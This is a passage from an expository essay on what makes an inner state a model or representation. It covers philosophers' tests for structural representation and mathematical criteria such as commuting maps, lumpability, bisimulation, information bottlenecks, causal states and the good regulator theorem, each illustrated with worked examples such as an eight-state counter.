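Ruth Millikan looked instead at the mechanisms that use a state. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance, and the direction and distance that other bees then fly depend on the dance. Dances helped earlier bees when the dances matched the location of the nectar, so a dance that fails to match it is wrong. The bees don't have to understand any of this. Dances could be wrong quite often, as long as the successful ones explain why bees still dance.

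Dretske and Millikan replace the user's purpose with a history of learning or natural selection. Ramsey objects that having a function is not enough to make a state a representation. Engineers put the metal strip in a thermostat because it indicates the temperature, but Ramsey considers it only a causal link. A heart can also fail at its function without misrepresenting anything. History may explain what would count as an error, but it leaves open Ramsey's question of how the state serves as a representation.

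### Emulators

Rick Grush proposed that the brain uses representations to control movement. When someone reaches quickly for a cup, signals from the arm take a noticeable fraction of a second to affect the brain's commands. In his account, the brain also sends a copy of each command to an emulator, an inner circuit that responds to commands roughly as the arm does. Neuroscientists usually call this a forward model. The emulator's output is available before the real signals arrive, so the brain can adjust the movement sooner.

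The real signals can then correct the emulator. Grush borrowed a method from control engineering that works, in its simplest form, like this:

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed position − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the senses are more reliable. If the emulator estimates that the hand is 30 centimetres from the body, the senses indicate 34, and K is 0.25, then the new estimate is 31.

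The brain can also hold back the command to the muscles and send only the copy to the emulator. The emulator then simulates the movement while the arm stays still, which is how Grush explains our ability to imagine moving. A thermostat, by contrast, can't simulate a colder day by bending its own strip.

An emulator of an arm need not be built like one. A long enough table of commands and resulting positions would give the same predictions, although it would only approximate the arm's behaviour. A system can therefore run offline even if its inner workings don't resemble those of its target.

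### Similarity that causes success

*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) argues that resemblance between an inner structure and the world can cause success. Its example is the map in a rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. Place cells there fire when the rat is in particular places. How strongly two of these cells tend to fire together corresponds to how their places are arranged, so the overall pattern mirrors the layout of a maze.

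It might seem simpler to say that the structure of the map causes success, without mentioning resemblance. A maze with a single fork shows what this would miss:

| Food on the rat's map | Food in the maze | Rat turns | Rat finds food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | Yes |
| Left | Right | Left | No |
| Right | Left | Right | No |
| Right | Right | Right | Yes |

The map alone determines which way the rat turns, but the rat finds food only if the map matches the maze. If an experimenter changed both so that they still matched, the rat would behave differently but find food just as well. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski rely on James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. They imagine an experiment in which someone distorts the map by a known amount and measures how much worse the rat becomes at finding food.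 They did not run this experiment, so it clarifies their claim but does not confirm it.

They also argue that an inner map can be too detailed. A very detailed map takes more time and energy to build and use, and a statistical model that fits past experience too closely predicts new cases badly. On this account, losing detail is useful because animals have limited resources, but an accurate map that lost no detail would still represent the maze.

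Nicholas Shea adds that the relations among the inner states must affect what the system does. Suppose vervet monkeys give higher-pitched alarm calls for taller predators. Ordering the calls by pitch would then also order the predators by height, but if the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare pitches, they don't use this correspondence. A rat planning a shortcut, by contrast, needs to know how places on its map relate to one another.

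Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* (2026) shows that philosophers have used "exploit" in several senses, with different results. A cell in a cricket's ear might fire 50 times as fast when it picks up a bat's ultrasound as when it doesn't. If someone changed the ratio to 100 without changing the cell's effects, the cricket would escape just as well, so it uses the two states but not the relation between them.

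Bees that learn to associate yellow flowers with nectar use a relation. The strength of the association in the bee's brain corresponds to a lasting connection between yellow flowers and nectar. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, bees there learn a connection that will disappear with the paint, and they will do worse than bees near a field of sunflowers. But probably no part of the bee's brain monitors the strength of the association, as Shea's condition requires. Artiga's example of a mechanism that meets this condition comes from a disputed theory of vision, in which cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in step when one object has both properties, and other cells respond to the timing.

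### Four tests

Paweł Gładziejewski had earlier based a list of conditions on how people use ordinary maps. An inner structure must resemble its target, guide action through that resemblance, work when separated from the target, and produce errors that the system can detect. Most other accounts require only that errors be possible. With the last condition weakened to match, the literature suggests four tests.

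Inner states pass the correspondence test if the relations among them match relations in the target. The rat's map passes if the pattern of which cells fire together matches the layout of the maze. Passing proves little by itself because correspondences are easy to find, as Newman showed in his argument about structure. Dretske would not require a correspondence, since a single state can indicate a condition. Nor would people who think that the brain uses word-like symbols, because the word "maze" does not have the structure of a maze.

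A second test is whether the system's use of the state depends on the correspondence. If distorting the rat's map makes the rat worse at finding food, the map passes. The layout of the primary visual cortex might fail, even though neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Artiga notes that this layout may exist only because short connections save energy. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections would not harm vision. Scientists who call any reliable correlation a representation would reject this test. *What are we talking about?* reports that scientists use the term for things ranging from simple correlations to offline models of the world.

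A state can be in error if it can fail to match its target while still being about it. When someone moves the food overnight, the rat's map is wrong, and the rat goes to the old place. Gładziejewski would also want the rat to be able to register the failure. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that correspondence is enough to make anything true or false. A key has to match a lock to open it, for example, but nobody says that a key that doesn't fit is mistaken about the lock.

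The key would also fail the remaining test, which is whether the system uses the state when the target is absent or only imagined. Place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes while a rat is asleep or planning. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say the rat presumably uses these sequences to choose a route, but the firing alone doesn't establish this. Some philosophers, including Miłkowski in other work, think a state can represent something without passing this test. After all, a driver following satellite navigation uses a map of the road the car is on.

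These tests work better for states that describe the world than for states that direct action. An intention to pick up a cup isn't false just because the cup is still on the table. Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can produce the same outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in the motor areas of the brain might produce a grasp with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object. A nerve cell that only makes one muscle contract is a trigger, the counterpart of a detector.

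### Machines that do without models

Tim van Gelder's best-known example of control without representation is the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies cos θ = g/(lω²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms 0.3 metres long settle at about 48 degrees at 67 turns a minute and about 59 degrees at 76 turns a minute.

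An engineer could instead build a device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor has no such steps. Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed, because the two match only when the engine runs steadily. At other times, each continually changes the other. Equations for this interaction explain what the governor does, and van Gelder saw no point in calling a part a representation if doing so explained nothing more.

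William Bechtel replied that the angle does stand in for the speed, because the valve responds to the speed only through the arms. However, the governor looks like a detector under the four tests. A stiff joint could put the arms at the wrong angle, but the governor cannot raise them to simulate how a faster engine would behave.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots on the principle that the world is its own best model. They had no central map. Layers of simple behaviours connected their sensors to their motors. One layer might steer a robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. Facchin describes similar later robots, called DidaBots, which gather cubes into clusters. A DidaBot turns away from any cube it senses at its side, but it can't sense a cube directly in front, so it pushes that cube along. When it senses another cube at its side, it turns away and leaves the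 first one nearby, so clusters form without any robot having a plan of one.

Such machines show that useful and even complicated behaviour is weak evidence for an inner model, but not that models are never needed. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied that some tasks are "representation-hungry" because they concern things that are absent or merely possible. A DidaBot, for example, can't work out tonight where to push tomorrow's cubes. Chess is closer to this kind of task, since a player has to consider positions that have not yet occurred.

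### Detectors that pass the tests

Facchin raises a different objection to structural representations, arguing that some detectors meet all of Gładziejewski's conditions. A thermostat's strip gets longer as the room gets hotter, so its states correspond to temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had answered that the thermostat does not rely on the order of the lengths. It would still work if the strip were shortest at a moderate temperature, as long as each length switched the furnace correctly.

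Facchin responds that the order in time does matter. If the room goes from cold to mild to hot but the strip goes through its states for cold, then hot, then mild, the thermostat will fail. Every working detector must therefore share at least this temporal structure with its target.

To show that the other conditions don't help, Facchin describes a smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy fumes. The fumes stay near the floor after the fire is out, and the alarm can't detect them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge while the fire burns and then releases it slowly, keeping the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more charge and more fumes, so the charge corresponds to the fumes even though the alarm has no contact with them. A timer and a heat sensor can switch the alarm off if there was no fire, which amounts to detecting an error. The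 device meets all four conditions, but Facchin thinks the capacitor is plainly just a battery.

Artiga thinks the two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "exploiting a correspondence". Detectors do exploit one if this only means that the correspondence helps explain why each state occurs at the right time, but simple detectors don't if it means that the system uses relations among the states. A list pairing each state of the thermostat's strip with a temperature and a response would completely explain the thermostat's success, including the order in which the states occur.

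The capacitor is harder to dismiss. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow that a detector may share a cause with its target, as the charge and the fumes do. But once the fire is out, the charge falls by itself, roughly as the fumes clear. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski count an internal process that simulates its surroundings in this way as a structural representation. A defender could accept the capacitor as a very simple model that differs from a rat's map in how many relations it captures and how freely the system can run it.

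Others draw the line between detectors and structural representations elsewhere or not at all. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argued that detectors are structural representations. Corey Maley argues that analogue and structural representations are the same kind of thing, according to *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon's summary of a recent collection. The liquid in a thermometer is an analogue representation with one dimension, and a photograph is one with several. Artiga doubts that stricter definitions will rescue the distinction, because the conditions they add, such as offline use, may then explain why something counts as a representation. That would undermine the claim that structure alone makes something a representation, but the tests would still be useful as separate questions.

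The dispute affects what neuroscientists should look for. In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) ask whether a neural response is sensitive and specific to a feature, stays the same when other features change, and affects later processing. Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and Ramsey object that a causal link alone could explain such findings equally well, and want evidence of how higher-level computations use the state. Kenneth Aizawa replies that scientists can also infer representations as the best explanation of behaviour, just as they infer other unobserved things.

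### The scientist's model and the system's own

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski are realists, who hold that a system either contains a representation or doesn't, however anyone describes it. On another view, representations are something an observer attributes to a system. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. One of his examples was a chess computer, whose moves a human opponent can best predict by assuming that it wants to win and will choose well.

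In *Representation Re-construed*, Mikio Akagi proposes more narrowly that scientists ascribe representations only to systems they regard as organisms. This would explain why they say that nerve cells represent things but don't say that firing pins do. Shea suggests that realists could also learn something from the attribution view. An agent's representations have to be reasonably coherent, so scientists should ascribe them together instead of one at a time.

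Realists have to be especially careful not to mistake a scientist's model of a system for a model inside it. Astronomers solve equations to predict where Mars will be, but nothing inside Mars solves them. Critics have accused users of neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle of making this mistake. The principle describes anything with a boundary between itself and its surroundings as if it were estimating what lies outside.

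Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that they distinguish the scientist's model from the thing it describes, which itself behaves like a model. However, if something can be modelled as estimating a quantity, they count it as representing that quantity, and they concede that coupled things have models of each other in a "very trivial" sense. Two pendulum clocks that synchronise on the same wall would have such models. Neither clock could use its model to predict what the other would do on a different wall, so the equations do not determine whether a system has a model in the more demanding sense.

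Dennett described a chess example on which the two views disagree. The designer of one program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, but its code contained no such rule, and the habit arose from the rest of its calculations. A realist can say that the designer had a model of how the program played and that the program contained no such belief. For Dennett, the description's success in predicting the program's moves is a good reason to accept it.

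## The mathematics of losing information

Kühne treats every model as a projection, which loses information about its original. Information theory measures that loss in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Among maps that lose exactly the same number of bits, some give models and others don't, so the amount of loss can't determine which maps give models.

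### A counter with eight states

A counter shows a number from 0 to 7, goes up by one at each step and returns to 0 after 7. If all eight numbers are equally likely, it takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which one the counter shows, so its state contains 3 bits of information. Suppose one observer records only whether the number is odd or even, and another only whether it is in the lower half (0 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 7). Each observer keeps 1 of the 3 bits and loses the other 2.

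| Number now | Next number | Odd or even, now and next | Half, now and next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | even, odd | lower, lower |
| 1 | 2 | odd, even | lower, lower |
| 2 | 3 | even, odd | lower, lower |
| 3 | 4 | odd, even | lower, upper |
| 4 | 5 | even, odd | upper, upper |
| 5 | 6 | odd, even | upper, upper |
| 6 | 7 | even, odd | upper, upper |
| 7 | 0 | odd, even | upper, lower |

An even count is always followed by an odd one, and an odd count by an even one. So the first observer can stop watching the counter, switch the record between even and odd at every step, and never be wrong.

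The second observer can't do this, because "lower" sometimes leads to "lower" and sometimes to "upper". The best simple guess is "no change", which is right for six of the eight numbers. An observer who repeats that guess for four steps still forecasts "no change", but four steps move every number into the other half, so the forecast is always wrong.

The odd-or-even record, with its rule for switching, is a small model of the counter. The "no change" rule is a cheap approximation. It is usually right for one step, but nothing in it corresponds to the counter's progress towards the next half.

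There are 35 ways to divide eight numbers into two groups of four, and each keeps exactly 1 bit. Only the division into odd and even lets you predict the next group from the current one. For this to work, each step must move all the members of a group to the same group. They can't stay in their own group, because repeated steps from any number reach all eight. Each step must therefore swap the two groups, so neighbouring numbers are always in different groups.

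### Two routes to the same answer

The general condition is that simplifying and then stepping gives the same result as stepping and then simplifying. If f is the target's step, φ the simplification and g the step of the simplified system, then for every state x:

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

Mathematicians say that stepping and simplifying commute. Starting from 5, stepping to 6 and then simplifying gives "even", and so does simplifying to "odd" and then stepping. No g does this for the halves, because 2 and 3 are both "lower", but the number after 2 is "lower" and the number after 3 is "upper". If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, since each step then starts from a correct record.

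The condition doesn't require any loss of information. An exact copy satisfies it, with a φ that changes nothing. A chess program's inner search also satisfies it, since its errors come from how it chooses moves, not from how it represents the board.

At the other extreme, a map that sends all eight numbers to a single state also satisfies the condition. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) classes such constant maps as computationally trivial, along with maps that keep only a source of pure noise and discard the rest of the system. Both pass the corresponding tests for a self-contained level of description. Of the 4,140 ways to group the counter's eight numbers, only four satisfy the condition. They keep, respectively, everything, the remainder after division by 4, the remainder after division by 2, and nothing.

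What counts as a step also matters. If we read the counter only every fourth step, the half changes at every reading, so the second observer's bit becomes perfectly predictable. The same map can therefore give a model of the four-step process but only an approximation of the one-step process.

### The condition under other names

A map between two machines that satisfies the equation is a homomorphism, the notion Roger Conant and Ross Ashby used in their theorem about regulators. Being a homomorphism is a stricter requirement than preserving only the relation "can come next". The halves preserve that relation if the simplified system allows "lower" to lead to either half, and almost any grouping preserves it if the simplified system allows enough transitions.

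For processes that involve chance, the corresponding property is lumpability. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Lumpability concerns whether a chain is still a Markov chain after some of its states are merged, and John Kemeny and Laurie Snell did early work on it, according to *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018). Suppose the counter sticks 10% of the time. The odd-or-even record then changes with probability 0.9 whatever the number is, so it is still a Markov chain. The chance of moving from the lower to the upper half is 0 at number 2 but 0.9 at number 3, so the halves aren't lumpable in the usual, strong sense. Weak lumpability requires the merged chain to be a Markov chain only for some starting probabilities.

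Bisimulation extends the idea to an agent that acts. In a Markov decision process, the agent chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of bisimilar states. For example, a robot can ignore the colour of a corridor's walls if the colour affects neither rewards nor movement.

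A homomorphism between decision processes can also match actions with different names. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is on the ground, and the left leg when the right one is.

Causal abstraction adds interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), carrying out an intervention in the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simpler model.

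This can rule out a model that forecasts well. Suppose a model treats a low barometer needle as the cause of storms. It may predict storms correctly as long as nobody touches the needle, but it will wrongly predict a storm if someone pushes the needle down.

Exact transformation, an early definition by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, covers only a chosen set of interventions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) reports that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern found examples suggesting it was too flexible. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls exact transformation perhaps the weakest notion in the literature. Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction also requires the simpler model to allow every intervention on its own variables.

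### When the two routes nearly agree

Few useful simplifications satisfy the equation exactly, so mathematicians have worked out how much harm a small mismatch can do. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, measure the error by adding up the differences between the predicted and the true probability of each state. The total ranges from 0 to 2. For a simplified chain with ordinary probabilities, they prove that:

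error after k steps ≤ initial error + k × (largest mismatch in one step)

In the counter example, suppose the second observer knows that the number is in the lower half and gives each of its four numbers a probability of 1/4. The natural rule is to stay in the same half with probability 3/4 and change with probability 1/4. The mismatch in one step is 0.75, which is also the exact error after the first step. After three steps the bound is 2.25, which is above the maximum possible error of 2 and so does not limit the error. After four steps the rule still gives the lower half a probability of about 53%, although the counter is certain to be in the upper half. For the odd-or-even record the mismatch is 0, so the bound stays at 0.

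In decision problems, errors far in the future usually matter less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A bisimulation metric uses this to measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, give the distance as:

d(s, s′) = the largest value, over all actions, of (difference in reward + γ × distance between the next states)

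When the next states are uncertain, the last term measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is at least as large as the difference between the best total rewards an agent can expect from the two states. If the rewards differ by 0.1 at every step forever and γ is 0.9, the distance is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Tao and colleagues extend the metric to states in two different decision processes, which gives tighter bounds on the error from merging states.

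*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward errors and transition errors separately and shows that both accumulate over discounted steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error that recurs at every step can add up to ten times its single-step size.

Rosas combines such a bound with the time an agent spends learning:

error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

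The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error comes from the simplification, so more practice on the simplified problem can't remove it. Rosas proposes that an agent start with a coarse simplification and refine it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. In tests on small control problems, agents that followed this rule performed almost optimally while discarding much of the information about states and actions. If the abstraction error must be zero and the map is deterministic, the method gives exact bisimulations and homomorphisms.

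Planning doesn't always require even approximate agreement at every step. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), a paper on planning at several levels, proves that some simplifications meet its exact conditions for planning even though no matching homomorphism exists. Similarly, the halves of the counter become predictable at a longer time step.

### Bits and errors

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, ignores steps and asks how few bits are enough to describe something if the description may contain errors. Someone first chooses a distortion function, which gives each pairing of an original with a description a penalty. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, state the definition:

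R(D) = the smallest I(X; X̃) for which the average distortion is at most D

X is the original, X̃ is the description, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one carries about the other.

For a fair coin toss, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula becomes:

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Recording tosses of a fair coin without errors takes 1 bit per toss. If 11% of the tosses can be wrong, it takes only about half a bit per toss. A good code can describe 1,000 tosses in about 500 bits with about 110 errors. Recording the first 500 tosses and guessing the rest would also take 500 bits, but would produce about 250 errors. The code has to encode many tosses together, because it can't use half a bit for a single toss.

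The distortion function also determines which details are worth keeping. Suppose the penalty for a wrong estimate of the counter's number is its distance from the right answer. Someone who knows only that the number is in the lower half can guess 1 and be off by 1 on average, while someone who knows only that it is even will be off by at least 2 on average. By this measure, knowing the half is better than knowing the parity, although the current half predicts later halves less well than the current parity predicts later parities. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of MP3 files, which leave out sounds that people can't hear, so an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only information in the recording.

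### Keeping what predicts something else

Tishby and colleagues object that an arbitrary distortion function is really an arbitrary choice of features. They propose choosing another variable, Y, and keeping whatever in X helps to predict it. Their information bottleneck minimises:

I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y)

The first term is the length of the description. The second is how much information the description gives about Y, weighted by β. For a recording of speech, Y might be the words or the speaker's identity, and each choice would preserve different parts of the sound.

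For the counter, suppose Y is the half that the next number will be in. One bit is enough to predict Y exactly, but it isn't the second observer's bit. It separates 7, 0, 1 and 2, which lead to the lower half, from 3, 4, 5 and 6, which lead to the upper half. However, this bit doesn't determine its own next value, because 1 and 2 are in the same group but the numbers after them, 2 and 3, are not.

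Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, point out that the bottleneck method usually loses some predictive power. It accepts a loss of up to 1/β bits of information about Y for each bit it saves in the description, and they call the choice of β ad hoc. They recommend the method for practical data compression, but prefer summaries that keep all the predictive information for describing the structure of a natural process.

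### Causal states

A causal state is a set of pasts that all give the same probabilities for every possible future. The main result of *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) is that these sets form the coarsest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

No summary of the past can predict better than the whole past, since it contains no additional information. Causal states predict as well as the whole past because they merge only pasts with identical forecasts. A summary that merged pasts from two causal states would average two different forecasts, making its predictions less certain. Any other summary that predicts as well as the causal states must therefore split them into smaller groups, apart from cases with probability zero.

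The number of causal states determines how much each observer of the counter must remember to predict their own record. The record of odd and even has two causal states, so predicting it takes 1 bit. The record of halves has eight, because the length of the current run reveals the exact number. For example, someone who has written "upper, lower, lower" knows that the number is now 1. A model that predicts the halves therefore needs all 3 bits of the counter, even though both observers write down only 1 bit at a time.

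A fair coin has only one causal state, however long the record of past tosses, because past tosses don't change the odds of the next one. For systems that respond to inputs, *AI in a vat* (2025) shows that merging bisimilar states in any world model that depends only on past inputs and outputs produces the system's causal states.

### Keeping only what planning needs

A planner may not need to predict everything it observes. Many planning methods repeatedly estimate each state's value by adding the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, a calculation called a Bellman update. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function assigns a number to each state. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions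 if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and value function in those sets.

Suppose a door leads to the kitchen or the garden with equal probability, and a robot's value function assigns 10 to both. A model in which the door always leads to the kitchen gives the same update as the true probabilities. If the robot also has to plan with a function that assigns 10 to the kitchen and 4 to the garden, the model is no longer equivalent to the truth, because it gives 10 when the true average is 7.

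Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only reduce the number of equivalent models, until only the perfect model remains. They also show that planning with an equivalent model gives the same answer as planning with the true one if the models agree for every policy and updating any function in the set always gives another function in the set. As with the counter, the simplified calculation can then run for many steps without leaving the cases for which it is correct.

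The usual way to train a model is to make the agent's observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues show that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They compared the two methods on a grid with four rooms, a game of catching falling objects and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when they had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) repeats the criticism that classical methods don't account for how an agent will use a model, and so may produce models that capture irrelevant details. Grimm and colleagues suggest that several successful programs, including the game-playing program MuZero, learn roughly value-equivalent models.

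By Minsky's definition, the robot's model of the door is good for planning but bad for someone who wants to know where the door leads. It preserves the value of what happens but loses some information about what happens.

### A lossy map that models nothing

Conklin writes that the idea of a model already implies that a language model is a compression of its training data. One could go further and claim that any lossy map from one domain to another is a model.

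Losing information is not enough to make something a model. A hash function, for example, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Suppose a weather service hashes a one-megabyte file of each day's readings. This maps each day's weather to a string and loses more than 99.99% of the bits. But if one temperature changes by a tenth of a degree, about half of the 256 bits change, so days with almost the same weather have unrelated strings. Nobody can tell from today's string whether it rained or what tomorrow's string will be.

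After a year, someone could list which string followed which. In practice no two files have the same string, so the list would satisfy the commuting equation for those days, but it would be useless on the first new day. It would satisfy the equation only because someone drew it up after the fact, as with Newman's pairing of a structure with a spoon, a bridge and the Moon.

Minsky might call the string a model to a very small extent, because we can use it to answer one question, whether two files are identical. But we could also answer that question with a full copy of the file, so the string's usefulness doesn't come from the loss of information.

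In Conklin's account, good compression not only loses information but also puts things that matter in similar ways close together, which helps a system deal with new cases. A hash function, by contrast, scatters such things. Shalizi and Crutchfield make a related point with an imaginary encyclopedia from a Borges essay, which sorts animals into groups such as those that belong to the Emperor and those that have just broken a flower vase. Any function of the past sorts pasts into groups, but they say that a grouping captures a pattern only if it makes the future more predictable than it would be if each event were independent of the others.

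### What the definitions leave open

These results are theorems, so anyone who accepts the definitions must accept them. But they apply only after someone has specified the target, its variables and the measure of error.

Whether a small model exists can depend on what it has to predict. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden coin that an agent can either toss again or leave alone. After each action, the agent gets an unreliable reading of the coin. If it leaves the coin alone for longer and longer, the readings can produce infinitely many degrees of confidence, so an exact model of the coin's responses to every possible series of actions needs infinitely many states. But if the agent's program never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, a finite model can predict everything the agent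 and the coin do together. That model can't reliably predict what would happen if the agent left the coin alone ten times in a row.

Measures of error involve a similar choice. In *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023), for example, the modeller can give more weight to some interventions than to others, so two people could rank the same simplifications differently without either making a mistake.

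John Wentworth, who researches abstraction, thinks that the world largely determines the choice of variables. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth argues that noise destroys most information about an object before it can affect anything far away. Only a small summary survives, such as the position and orientation of a water bottle, so many kinds of agents should come to use roughly the same summaries. Wentworth has proved theorems about which information survives over long distances, but said that the mathematics did not yet address which agents would use it. The summary can also depend on direction. If a house broadcasts a television programme from one aerial and its residents' heart rates from another, distant receivers on different sides will get different summaries.

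The commuting equation also does not show that one thing represents another. A lamp in another city that blinks in time with the counter satisfies the equation, but it does not represent the counter. Likewise, neither of two identical chess programs that have never interacted represents the other.

Wentworth notes that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally, even though everything in between would look like noise. So even optimal behaviour doesn't guarantee that anyone could find a simple match between the system's inner states and the world.

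## Theorems about regulators and agents

Several theorems conclude that anything that does a certain job well enough must be a model of what it deals with, or must have one. They seem to let us prove that a system has a model from its success at a task, without looking inside it. But "model" has a different meaning in almost every theorem, and one definition is so broad that even a doorstop has a model.

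### The good regulator theorem

A regulator responds to changing conditions so as to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary from shot to shot, and the hunter's brain has to adjust so that the shot hits anyway. Their proof uses three variables:

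- S, the state of the system that the regulator has to deal with, which varies at random;
- R, the regulator's response, whose probabilities can depend on S;
- Z, the outcome, which S and R together determine.

A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The entropy is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same, and about 1.58 bits if there are three equally likely outcomes. Entropy does not measure whether an outcome is desirable, so a thermostat that reliably kept a living room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would count as optimal, as Alfred Harwood notes in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

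The proof depends on the lemma that if an optimal regulator might give several responses to the same state, they all lead to the same outcome. Harwood explains this by supposing that in some state the regulator sometimes brings about outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂, and that z₁ is at least as common overall. If the regulator always brought about z₁ in that state, z₁ would become more common and z₂ rarer. That would lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal.

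When several responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without changing the entropy of the outcomes. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator because it makes no random choices. Its response is a function of the state, R = h(S), which is what they mean by calling it a model.

The function h can preserve all the information about the state or none of it. Suppose the state is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the regulator can respond with 0, 1 or 2. "Modulo 3" means the remainder after division by 3.

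| State s | Responses that make s + r equal 0 modulo 3 | Responses that make s × r equal 0 modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the outcome is the state s plus the response r, modulo 3, a regulator that always gives the same response leaves all three outcomes equally likely. To hold the outcome at 0, it has to give a different response to each state, so anyone who sees the response can work out the state. Holding the outcome at 1 or 2 is equally good by the entropy measure and also requires a different response to each state.

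This case also illustrates the lemma. Suppose the regulator responds correctly to states 0 and 1, but in state 2 it gives response 1 or response 2 with equal probability. In that state, response 1 leads to outcome 0 and response 2 leads to outcome 1. Outcome 0 then has probability 5/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always gives response 1 in state 2, the entropy falls to 0.

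If the outcome is s × r modulo 3, where s is the state and r is the regulator's response, the regulator can respond with 0 every time. This is optimal, but the response carries no information about the state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives the example of a golfer on ground sloped so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's location, because a constant is trivially a function of any variable. But the angle doesn't model the location in any interesting sense.

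A regulator could also respond at random in state 0 and still produce outcome 0 every time, but its response would then not be a function of the state. Conant and Ashby accept that such a regulator is optimal without being a model, and describe it as unnecessarily complex. So the theorem does not cover "every good regulator", despite the paper's title. Their summary also calls the simplest optimal regulator "isomorphic" with the system, although the proof only provides a function, which can assign the same response to every state. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025), for example, still uses the stronger reading, describing good regulation as a one-to-one relationship.

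The thermostat, a favourite example of a regulator, raises a further difficulty. In the proof, R responds directly to S, but a commenter on Harwood's post pointed out that an ordinary thermostat senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not the weather outside. Others replied that the feedback can be redrawn as a chain of separate moments, but the commenter did not accept this. Conant and Ashby had drawn a similar distinction with a cow in a cold wind. A centre in the cow's brain generates more heat once its blood has cooled, but nerves in its skin usually detect the cold air and trigger a response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby considered responding to cooled blood the inferior method because it only works after an error has occurred.

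### Storing information before the task is known

John Wentworth called the 1970 paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he objects that the regulator receives the system's exact state as input, so it could just pass that state on and still count as a model, however complicated the system.

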